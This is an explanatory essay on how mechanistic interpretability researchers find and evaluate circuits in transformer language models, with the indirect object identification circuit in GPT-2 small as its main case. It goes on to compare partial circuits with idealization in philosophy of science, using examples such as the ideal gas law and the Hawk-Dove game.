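# Idealization and partial explanation in circuit analysis

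## What is a circuit, and in what ways can it be incomplete?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Engineers design this procedure, but that doesn't mean they know how the trained network produces its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this by examining the network's internal computations. In circuit analysis, one of their main methods, they choose a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and look for a small part of the network that produces it, called a circuit.

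A circuit rarely reproduces all of the behaviour it is meant to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the typical share at 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour. A circuit therefore describes the network as simpler than it is. Philosophers of science have long studied models that simplify their subject, including those they call idealizations, and their work offers one way to judge when a partial circuit is good enough.

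### The transformer as a graph

Most circuit analysis today concerns the transformer, the design behind current language models. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the transformer predicts the next token. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer in a stack then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets every layer use what earlier layers have added.

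A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At the last word of a sentence, for instance, a head can bring in information about a name that appeared ten words earlier. The MLP separately transforms the information already at each position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often study because of its modest size, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP.

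Leaving aside a rescaling step, the state of the network after its last layer L is a plain sum:

final state = initial vectors + attention output 1 + MLP output 1 + … + attention output L + MLP output L

Each attention layer's output is in turn the sum of its heads' outputs. This additive structure makes it natural to ask how much a single component contributed. But what a component adds depends on what earlier components have added, so researchers draw the network as a graph. The nodes are the components, and an edge runs from one component to a later one when the output of the first enters the input of the second.

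A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a particular input, so they change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same. The network converts its final state into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Circuit researchers usually need a single number for how well the model does a task. They often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", so the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". If the difference is d, the right name is e^d times as probable as the wrong one. The two names are therefore equally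 probable at a difference of 0, and the odds are about 55 to 1 in favor of the right name at a difference of 4.

### From the graph to a circuit

A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges in a model's computational graph that researchers propose as the cause of a given behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) also formally requires a circuit to contain at least one path from an input to an output. The nodes can be smaller than whole heads and MLP layers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used a separately trained network to split activations into finer units called features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a plural subject.

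*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a circuit study usually proceeds. Researchers pick a task and assemble prompts for it. They represent the model as a graph, then interfere with its nodes and edges to find the ones that matter for the task. They form and test hypotheses about what each one does, often over several rounds, and finally evaluate the whole circuit. Software now does much of the search for relevant parts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) explains that a program typically scores each edge on every prompt, averages the scores, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that performs well enough.

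To find out how a circuit performs by itself, researchers cannot simply cut it out, because its components need inputs of the usual form. Instead they run the network and overwrite everything outside the circuit with values that carry no information about the task. This is ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the three common versions side by side:

- Zero ablation sets the component's activation to 0.
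- Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the activation that the same component had on another prompt, drawn at random.

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on an earlier component's average activation. Mean ablation keeps that average. If a head outputs a name, mean ablation removes the information about which name it is but preserves the fact that the head outputs a name. Researchers repeat resample ablation over many random prompts and average the results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many activations. The two methods can give different results in a network that does not respond proportionally to its inputs.

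### The faithfulness score

Researchers then compare the circuit's performance with the full model's. Marks and colleagues use a normalized score, and many later studies have adopted a version of it:

f = (m(C) − m(0)) / (m(M) − m(0))

Here m is the task metric, for example the logit difference averaged over the prompts. M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and 0 is the model with everything ablated. The denominator is the gap in m between the full model and a model with no information about the particular prompt. The numerator is the part of this gap that the circuit closes.

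In an invented example, the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model has 0.5, and the circuit has 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. Dividing 3.3 by 4.0 would give 0.825, which includes performance that remains even when the whole model is ablated. On a prompt with a logit difference of 3.3, the circuit would still favour the right name, but by about 27 to 1, compared with about 55 to 1 for a difference of 4.0.

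The score f is not a true percentage, although people in the field often describe a score of 0.8 as "80 percent explained". It rises above 1 if the circuit outperforms the full model and falls below 0 if the circuit does worse than the ablated baseline. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.07 for one circuit and 3.48 for another, and the second score cannot mean that the circuit explains more than three times the behaviour.

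Researchers also have no agreed minimum for faithfulness. Rai and colleagues give 0.8 as the level that researchers generally require, while *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent living and non-living things, takes the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85. Marks and colleagues accepted far less when they examined how a small model chooses the verb after phrases like "The athlete that the managers like". To keep the number of nodes small enough to label by hand, they set a strict threshold for including a node, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. They still found an intelligible two-pathway algorithm in the circuit. Researchers therefore partly decide how incomplete a circuit will be when they give up some performance to keep it small enough to handle.

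Besides faithfulness, Wang and colleagues proposed two other standards, completeness and minimality. Completeness is the degree to which a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, including backup components. Minimality is the degree to which it contains no unnecessary components. Completeness is hard to measure because it requires knowing all the components that matter, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares methods of finding circuits, has no automated completeness score for ordinary models. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that even faithfulness scores partly reflect the researcher's choice of ablation. One reason is that ablating the rest of the network changes the circuit's own inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect.

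### Partial performance, partial coverage, partial understanding

A circuit can be incomplete in the sense that it reproduces only part of the model's performance on the task, a shortfall that f measures. In the invented example, 0.7 of the logit difference is missing, which is a fifth of the gap between the intact and the ablated model. Some of the shortfall may come from omitted components that, as Barez and colleagues suggest, handle edge cases or make the computation more robust. But the shortfall is a net figure. If the circuit leaves out one component that raises the logit difference by 1.5 and another that lowers it by 0.8, it still reaches 3.3 and scores 0.8, although both omitted components have larger effects than the missing 0.7.

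A circuit can also be incomplete in its coverage, because it accounts for only some inputs or only some of what the model does. This may not show up in f, which is computed from an average over prompts. Imagine ten prompts, on each of which the full model reaches 4.0 and the ablated model 0.5. One circuit reaches 3.3 on all ten. Another matches the full model on eight of them and does no better than the ablated model on the other two. Both average 3.3, so both score 0.8. Sharkey and colleagues warn that, in practice, performance varies so much between the prompts of one task that a circuit can fit the average well but individual prompts badly. One remedy that Barez and colleagues propose is to also report behavioural coverage, the share of prompts on which ablating the circuit's components changes the metric by more than a set amount. If the second circuit plays no part in the two prompts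 where it fails, its coverage is at most 0.8, whereas the first circuit's could be 1.

A circuit that scores well on the prompts on which researchers found it can be much less complete on other prompts. Rai and colleagues wrote several variants of each of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They searched for a separate circuit on each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model must name the object in a given box. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such prompts and 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, both circuits carried over to the other variant in only 43 pairs. Only one circuit carried over in 86 pairs,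 and neither did in 7.

A circuit's coverage is also limited on the output side. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" compares two tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands. In Wang and colleagues' task, GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49 percent, so about half of its probability goes to other tokens, but the metric almost entirely reflects how the two names compare. Barez and colleagues add that most methods trace the computation behind a single token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

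Finally, researchers may have located a circuit's components without fully understanding what they do. Méloux and colleagues separate the "where" of an explanation, the subgraph, from the "what", the algorithm it carries out. Ablation experiments provide evidence about the "where". In the extreme case where the circuit is the entire network, m(C) equals m(M) and the score is exactly 1, but nobody has learned anything about how the network works. Less extreme cases are common. Wang and colleagues worked out the roles of attention heads and left the MLP layers for later research, but kept the MLP layers running in all their experiments. The circuit's measured performance therefore depends on components whose roles they did not explain.

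This gap has narrowed more slowly than the others, since programs can find circuits far more easily than they can explain them. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), describing the roles of a circuit's components has usually taken several researchers and much time. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this work. The test used 84 small transformers built to have known circuits, with 163 components in all. The best of four language models assigned 79 percent of the components to the correct one of five broad role categories. For written descriptions of specific roles, the best average score was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The language models were given each correct circuit at the start, so all the errors concerned what its components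 do.

A score of 0.8 is evidence about a circuit's average performance on one set of prompts. It shows how far the circuit falls short on those prompts, but not what kind of omission is responsible. A physicist who calculates how fast a ball rolls down a ramp may ignore friction, but knows about the omission, can estimate the resulting error, and can put friction back when the surface is rough. An account of the tides based on the moon alone also gets most of the rise and fall right, but it leaves out the sun, a separate cause of tides, and so cannot explain why the tides are largest around new and full moon. The score doesn't show whether the missing part of a circuit is like the friction or like the sun.

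## What does the best-studied circuit recover, and what does it leave out?

The circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 is an early one, but researchers still try out new tests on it, so its gaps are unusually well documented.

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should output "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject of the second clause. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random first names, places and objects and varying which name comes first. A simple procedure gives the right answer: list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure, and they sorted those 26 into seven classes.

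### From the repeated name to the answer

At each position in the text, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. A head "attends to" a word when it puts much of its weight on that word. The weights depend on how well the query vector at the current position matches the key vector at each position the head can draw on.

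The circuit detects the repetition at the second "John". Three Duplicate Token Heads attend from there to the first "John" and pass on the information that the name has occurred before, and where. Six other heads detect the repetition in two steps. At "went", the word after the first "John", two Previous Token Heads record that the preceding word was "John". Four Induction Heads, active at the second "John", use this record to attend to "went", which also indicates where the first "John" was.

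Four S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject) then carry this information to the last word of the prompt, "to". They change the queries of the heads that will choose a name, so that those heads attend less to "John". To see what information mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, and found that this formula came close to the resulting logit differences:

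logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the heads carry the correct position of the first "John" and −1 if they carry the position of the other name. T is 1 if they carry the correct repeated name, 0 if they carry an unrelated name, and −1 if they carry "Mary". The circuit thus relies more on the position of the repeated name than on the name itself.

Finally, three Name Mover Heads attend from "to" to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise the logit of the name they attend to. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a single name. That name ranked among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

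### Heads that lower the right answer

The 16 heads in these five classes would be enough to carry out the procedure. The other ten fit it less well. Two of them, the Negative Name Mover Heads, attend to names as the Name Movers do but lower the logit of the name they attend to, which is usually the correct answer. When Wang and colleagues ablated both within the circuit, its average logit difference was 4.07, higher than the full model's 3.56. They speculated that the two heads keep the model's predictions from being too confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

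In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two heads on ordinary web text and found a more general rule. If earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, and the head makes "war" more likely by suppressing "love". On Wang and colleagues' prompts, the Name Movers also predict a word from earlier in the text, so the head suppresses it. This looks counterproductive because the researchers chose prompts on which copying a name is correct. To test the rule, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except attending to the predicted word and lowering its logit, and 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

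It is less clear why training produces such heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the heads may reduce overconfidence or correct crude copying by earlier heads. Some evidence for the second idea comes from Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from many stages of training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that the 160-million-weight Pythia model favours the repeated name early in training. At its lowest point, the model gave the right name the higher logit on only 31.7 percent of prompts, and the average logit difference was −0.75. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active, while the head that later suppresses that name gave it less than 1 percent of its attention. The parallel is loose, since the Pythia head lowers the wrong name's logit and the negative heads in GPT-2 small mostly lower the right name's.

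### Backup heads and what the model "uses"

Wang and colleagues found the last eight heads by accident. They ablated all three Name Movers to check that they had not missed any similar heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name. Wang and colleagues called these Backup Name Mover Heads and kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2 percent, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like Name Movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the repeated name.

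The negative heads also compensate when the Name Movers are removed. They have less of a copied prediction to suppress, so they lower the right answer less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the compensation on this task to the negative heads.

Such self-repair also occurs on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it in several families of models in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, excluding its influence on later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens.

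Some self-repair happens without backup components. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard length. Ablating a head often shortens that vector, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 percent of the self-repair they measured. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

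Self-repair makes it hard to define what the model uses. The Name Movers do most of the copying when measured by direct effect, and the backups do very little. But removing the Name Movers lowers performance by 5 percent, so ablation makes them look nearly dispensable. *The Hydra Effect* reports the same kind of disagreement for whole attention layers, where the two measures of importance correlate much less than researchers would expect. Both measurements are correct. An explanation of how GPT-2 small arrived at "Mary" on an ordinary run can leave the backups out, but a prediction of what the model will do after losing a head has to include them.

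### Three criteria and their results

Wang and colleagues' tests of the circuit take the second view. Let F(X) be the average logit difference when the heads in X run normally and all other heads are ablated. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C \ K is the circuit without a set of heads K. The three criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C.
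- Minimality: for every head v in C, there should be a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

All the scores use task prompts and mean ablation. Wang and colleagues calculated the averages separately for each template, using prompts with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Averages over the original prompts would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice, which is a large part of what the circuit has to work out. Averaging within a template keeps the grammar but removes the particular names, place and object.

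On faithfulness, the full model averages 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit reaches about 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's score. This often-cited percentage is a plain ratio, whereas the normalized score f also subtracts a fully ablated baseline. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) calculated f for the same 26 heads on new prompts and obtained 0.956 under mean ablation, though other ablations gave lower values.

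The completeness test repeats the comparison after removing the same heads from the circuit and the model. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. But if K is that mechanism, C \ K fails at the task while M \ K still succeeds, and we can tell from the gap that the circuit is incomplete. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps. A search that built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible found a difference of 3.09. This is also 87 percent of 3.56, but here a higher percentage means a less complete circuit. The sets that produced large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what those sets had in common.

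The circuit does better on minimality. For every head, there is some set K of other heads in the circuit such that, with K ablated, removing the head changes the result by at least 1 percent of the full logit difference. For example, with the other three S-Inhibition Heads ablated, removing the fourth lowers the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For the weakest backup heads, the change is only from 0.45 to 0.41.

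A simpler circuit shows why Wang and colleagues wanted more than faithfulness. It has 13 heads and omits the backup heads, the negative heads and three others. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, perhaps because it leaves out the negative heads, which lower the right answer's score. But ablating random sets or whole classes of heads is enough to show that it is incomplete. Including the backup and negative heads makes the circuit a better account of the model, though it does not bring the circuit's average performance closer to the model's.

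### MLP layers and other prompts

The MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running but did not explain, are essential to the task. Ablating the first one makes the model give the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Ablating any other single MLP layer does little, but ablating all of them except the first brings the average logit difference down to −1.1. Wang and colleagues also say they do not understand why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do.

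The circuit also doesn't fully explain how the model handles prompts that differ only slightly from the originals. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name on 23.4 percent of prompts, compared with 0.7 percent of the originals. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers had predicted from the circuit that repeating both names would cause errors, so the result modestly supports it. But if GPT-2 small discarded every repeated name, as the three-step procedure describes, it would have no name left to output. It still preferred the right name on more than three quarters of these prompts, so something outside that procedure must be helping.

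Later work suggests that even the original task may not have a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues' study of task variants included seven pairs from this task in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits carried over to the other variant, and in the seventh, neither did.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into groups that depended strongly on the order of the two names, and heads received different signals in different groups. Wang and colleagues' prompts mix the two orders and their scores average over both, so their circuit may be a composite of related mechanisms.

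### The prompts that the model gets wrong

Researchers disagree widely about how often GPT-2 small fails at this task, mostly because they count failures differently.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026), Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited the model's failures. They generated 300 prompts from four templates, 29 names, eight objects and eight places. They let the model continue each prompt and counted an answer as correct only if the first word was the correct name. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues instead checked whether the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one.

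| Study | What counts as right | Prompts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Right name has a higher logit than the repeated name | 100,000 | 99.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Right name has a higher logit than the repeated name | 100,000 | 99.1% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | First word of the model's continuation is the right name | 300 | 79.7% |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi say their figure is in line with Wang and colleagues' results, but the two are not comparable, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still continue with "the" or "his".

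Most of the failures in the audit came from prompts in which someone gives "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, and on 19 of the other 255. The scoring does not show whether it chose the wrong name on those 42 prompts. "The keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car", so many of the failures may have had nothing to do with confusing two people. Moghadasi and Ghaderi took their objects to be Wang and colleagues' own, but the usual list for the task, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives it, does not include keys. "The keys" therefore probably did not affect the earlier scores.

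As part of the audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi also compared 24,576 features inside the model on failed and successful prompts. The feature that best separated the two had an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys, which suggested that the computing sense of "keys" was interfering with the task. They tested this idea in three ways. When they removed the feature, the model got two of the 45 prompts right, down from three. A simple classifier predicted failure as well from the raw activations as from the 100 best features. And when they generated new prompts with five random seeds, "the keys" caused failures 75 to 93 percent of the time, but this feature ranked first for only one seed. Why the phrase causes these failures is still unknown.

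Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit directly, which none of the above does. They checked whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. They ran the circuit, under mean ablation, on all 884 and on 10,000 of the prompts that the model got right. The circuit agreed with the model on about 99.5 percent of the right answers but on only 15.2 percent of the errors, so it preferred the right name on most of the prompts that the model got wrong.

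The circuit agrees with the model far less often on the model's errors than on its right answers, and near ties, which any small disturbance would flip, explain little of this gap. Zhang and colleagues paired each error, where they could, with a right answer on which the model's preference was about equally weak. The circuit agreed with the model on 94.9 percent of these right answers and 14.8 percent of the errors.

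They then searched over heads and positions for the missing parts and found 63 to add to the original 26. When they tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to 41.3 percent at best. Covering most of the failures as well as the successes thus took more than three times as many parts.

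Many of the parts added in the larger circuit carry information about the object, which the three-step procedure ignores and mean ablation averages away. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information in the added heads with the corresponding information for "snack", 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had gained became correct answers. The object seems to affect the answer largely through the S-Inhibition Heads, because feeding only their altered signal to the original circuit's name-copying heads reproduced 120 of the errors. The heads that Wang and colleagues identified by studying correct answers are therefore also involved in errors, but the inputs that cause those errors come from outside the original circuit. Zhang and colleagues could not determine which property of the object matters, and even the larger circuit does not reproduce about a quarter of the model's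 errors.

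## What do philosophers of science mean by idealization?

Scientists often explain things using assumptions they know to be false. Philosophers of science call these idealizations. They agree that science is full of them, but disagree about why a false assumption can help an explanation and when it stops helping. Much of the argument concerns one example, the ideal gas law.

### The ideal gas law

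The law connects the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas:

PV = nRT

Here n is the amount of gas, R is a constant, and T is the temperature measured from absolute zero. If someone heats gas in a sealed, rigid container until T doubles, the pressure doubles too.

Physicists first found the ideal gas law by experiment and later derived it from a theory of molecules. *Non-Factive Understanding*, by Doyle, Egan and colleagues, sets out the derivation. It begins with a sum, Z, to which each possible state of the gas adds e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the state and k is another constant. If the N molecules are points that do not affect one another, each contributes a factor proportional to the volume, so Z is proportional to V^N. The pressure equals kT times the rate at which the natural logarithm of Z changes with V. That rate is N/V, so PV = NkT, which is the same as PV = nRT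 because Nk = nR.

Real molecules take up space, and they attract and repel one another. Doyle and colleagues point out that the assumption of no interaction conflicts with the rest of the gas law's derivation, since a gas needs some interaction to reach the equilibrium in which it has a definite temperature and pressure. They also doubt that the assumption is approximately true, because more than a few of the molecules interact. Yet the law that follows from it is approximately true of many gases. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, therefore distinguishes an idealization, such as the assumption that molecules do not interact, from an idealized representation, such as the gas law that the assumption makes possible.

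A more realistic equation, named after the physicist Johannes van der Waals, shows where the law works:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

In the van der Waals equation, the constant a represents the attraction between the molecules of a particular gas, and b represents the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law. Luo and Chua (2026) explain in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that the two equations nearly agree at low pressure and high temperature, which gives physicists a reason to trust the simpler one there. At high pressure or low temperature, the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate. It also cannot predict that a gas will condense into a liquid, which the van der Waals equation predicts at least roughly.

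Physicists can measure how much the law neglects by writing the correction as a series, called the virial expansion:

PV = nRT (1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …)

The coefficients B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. Expanding the van der Waals equation in the same way gives B = b − a/(RT), so the molecules' volume makes B larger and their attraction makes it smaller. Each further term contains another factor of the density, n/V, so the later terms shrink faster as the gas gets thinner. LibreTexts' *Another way of dealing with real gases*, part of an online chemistry textbook, says the B term alone is enough for most practical purposes. For a kilogram of oxygen in a 40-litre container at 25 °C, this term lowers the predicted pressure from 19.1 to 18.9 atmospheres.

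The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes measured coefficients for nitrogen. Combining those in NIST's *Index of Semiconductor Process Gases* with the density that the ideal gas law predicts gives the approximate size of the neglected terms:

| Nitrogen at | B term | C term |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C), 1 atmosphere | −0.02% | +0.0002% |
| 100 K (−173 °C), 1 atmosphere | −2% | +0.004% |
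| 300 K (27 °C), 100 atmospheres | −2% | +2.3% |

At room temperature and ordinary pressure, the terms that the ideal gas law neglects are tiny. At 100 atmospheres each is about 2 percent, but they have opposite signs and add up to only about 0.3 percent, so the law is still accurate. A small overall error can therefore result from larger omissions that happen to cancel.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

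Many philosophers distinguish idealization, which describes something as having a property it does not have, from abstraction, which leaves a detail out without introducing a falsehood. Treating the molecules of a gas as points is an idealization. The ideal gas law leaves out the colour of the gas and the shape of the container, which is an abstraction.

Potochnik defines idealizations more broadly, as assumptions that scientists make without regard for whether they are true, often knowing they are false. In *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, a review of Potochnik's 2017 book *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, Currie objects that this lumps idealization and abstraction together. Biologists who model cooperation, for example, often assume that organisms reproduce asexually and that a trait has the same effect on reproductive success in every individual that has it. The first assumption misdescribes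 a sexual species, but Currie suggests that the second may be closer to an abstraction, because it uses something like an average and ignores how individuals vary.

The line between abstraction and idealization is especially hard to draw in a mathematical model. Someone who drops the B term from the virial expansion has left something out, but has also written an equation in which B is zero, which is false of most gases at most temperatures. A similar problem arises in political philosophy, where Charles Mills criticised theories of justice for containing idealizations but accepted abstractions as harmless. After examining formal models of injustice, *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice* (2020) argues that the distinction does not help to sort good models from bad ones, and that it may exist only relative to a modeller's purpose.

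### Weisberg's three kinds

Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, describes idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories. His three kinds differ in the modeller's ultimate goal and in what justifies the distortion.

In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify a problem because they cannot yet solve the full one. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without resistance. He had no vacuum, so he studied cases with as little resistance as he could get and assumed that bodies in a vacuum would behave in nearly the same way. Such a simplification is justified only until better mathematics, computers or equipment make it unnecessary. Scientists should then remove it, with the eventual goal of a complete and accurate representation.

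Minimalist idealization keeps only the core causal factors, the ones that make a difference to whether the phenomenon occurs and to its essential character. Weisberg's example is Boyle's law, which says that the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. A common explanation of the law assumes that the gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure, including the collisions would not change the prediction. The simplification helps the explanation by isolating the causes that matter, so having more computing power is not a reason to remove it.

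Scientists who practise multiple-models idealization build several incompatible models without expecting one to turn out best, because the things they want from a model, such as precision and generality, often conflict. Weisberg gives the example of the US National Weather Service, which uses three models with different false assumptions because together they give the most accurate forecasts. In *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, Walmsley argues that this category misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important way of using many models together, and that Weisberg's category of minimalist idealization is too minimal.

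The same false assumption can be a different kind of idealization depending on why it is made. One physicist might ignore the forces between molecules because the full calculation is too hard, while another might ignore them because they have almost no effect on the pressure of a thin gas. Both would use the same equations, but only the first would need to provide a better model later.

Weisberg calls the goals behind these practices representational ideals. An ideal tells the modeller which features of the target to include and how accurately to represent them. He discusses five:

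- Completeness asks for every property of the target and every cause that acts on it, all represented as accurately as possible.
- Simplicity asks for as little as possible, provided that the model's behaviour still resembles the target's.
- The ideal he calls "1-causal" asks for the main causes of the phenomenon and nothing else.
- "Maxout" asks for the most precise and accurate output, whether or not the model's inner workings resemble the target's.
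- "P-generality" asks for a model that applies to as many possible targets as it can.

Nobody achieves completeness, but a modeller who aims for it has to treat each omission as something to correct later. Under the other ideals, some omissions are permanent. A forecaster who only wants accurate output can keep a model with an unrealistic mechanism, but someone who wants to know the main causes of a storm cannot.

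### Models of situations that do not exist

Rohwer and Rice (2013) argue in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* that Weisberg's categories leave out some of the best-known models in biology. Their main case is the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price devised to study why animals of many species hold back in fights over food or mates. This restraint is puzzling because an animal that fought all-out should leave more offspring than one that held back. Biologists at the time commonly explained the restraint as good for the species, but Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know whether natural selection acting on individuals could produce it.

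In the game, two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured animal loses C, which is greater than V. A Dove makes a display and retreats if the other animal attacks. Two Hawks each get (V − C)/2 on average, which is negative. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets V and the Dove gets 0, while two Doves get V/2 each. A Hawk does very well in a population of Doves, but a Dove does better than the others in a population of Hawks because it avoids injury. The two strategies do equally well when the share of Hawks is V/C. If V is 2 and C is 6, a third of the population plays Hawk, and both strategies get 2/3 on average.

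Rohwer and Rice count seven idealizations in the model, including an infinite population, random pairing and asexual reproduction. They argue that these are not Galilean, because even unlimited computing power would give no reason to remove them. More realistic detail would tie the model to one species, and the puzzle concerned many. They also reject the multiple-models category, because one model is enough, and the minimalist one, because the model is not meant to identify the causes at work in any actual population. It describes an imaginary population, and its purpose is to show whether individual selection could lead to restraint. They call this fourth kind hypothetical pattern idealization.

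In their terms, such a model is "explanatory" but is not an explanation. It helps us understand how restraint could evolve, but to explain why the males of a particular deer species rarely kill each other, biologists would need evidence about those deer.

### Potochnik's causal patterns

Potochnik thinks that models like these can explain actual phenomena partly because they are false. She argues that many causes influence any event, and often influence one another, while people can grasp only fairly simple relationships. Scientists therefore look for what she calls causal patterns, which are causal regularities of limited scope that may have exceptions. A causal pattern is a relationship in which changing one thing would change another over some range of circumstances. The ideal gas law describes such a pattern, and real gases follow it approximately within its range.

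A single event can follow many patterns. Potochnik imagines a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day. The pressure in the can rises with the temperature, as the gas law describes. The temperature rises because of the greenhouse effect: sunlight enters through the windows more easily than the infrared radiation from the warm seats can leave. Neither account is defective for leaving out what the other covers, and which one a person needs depends on the question.

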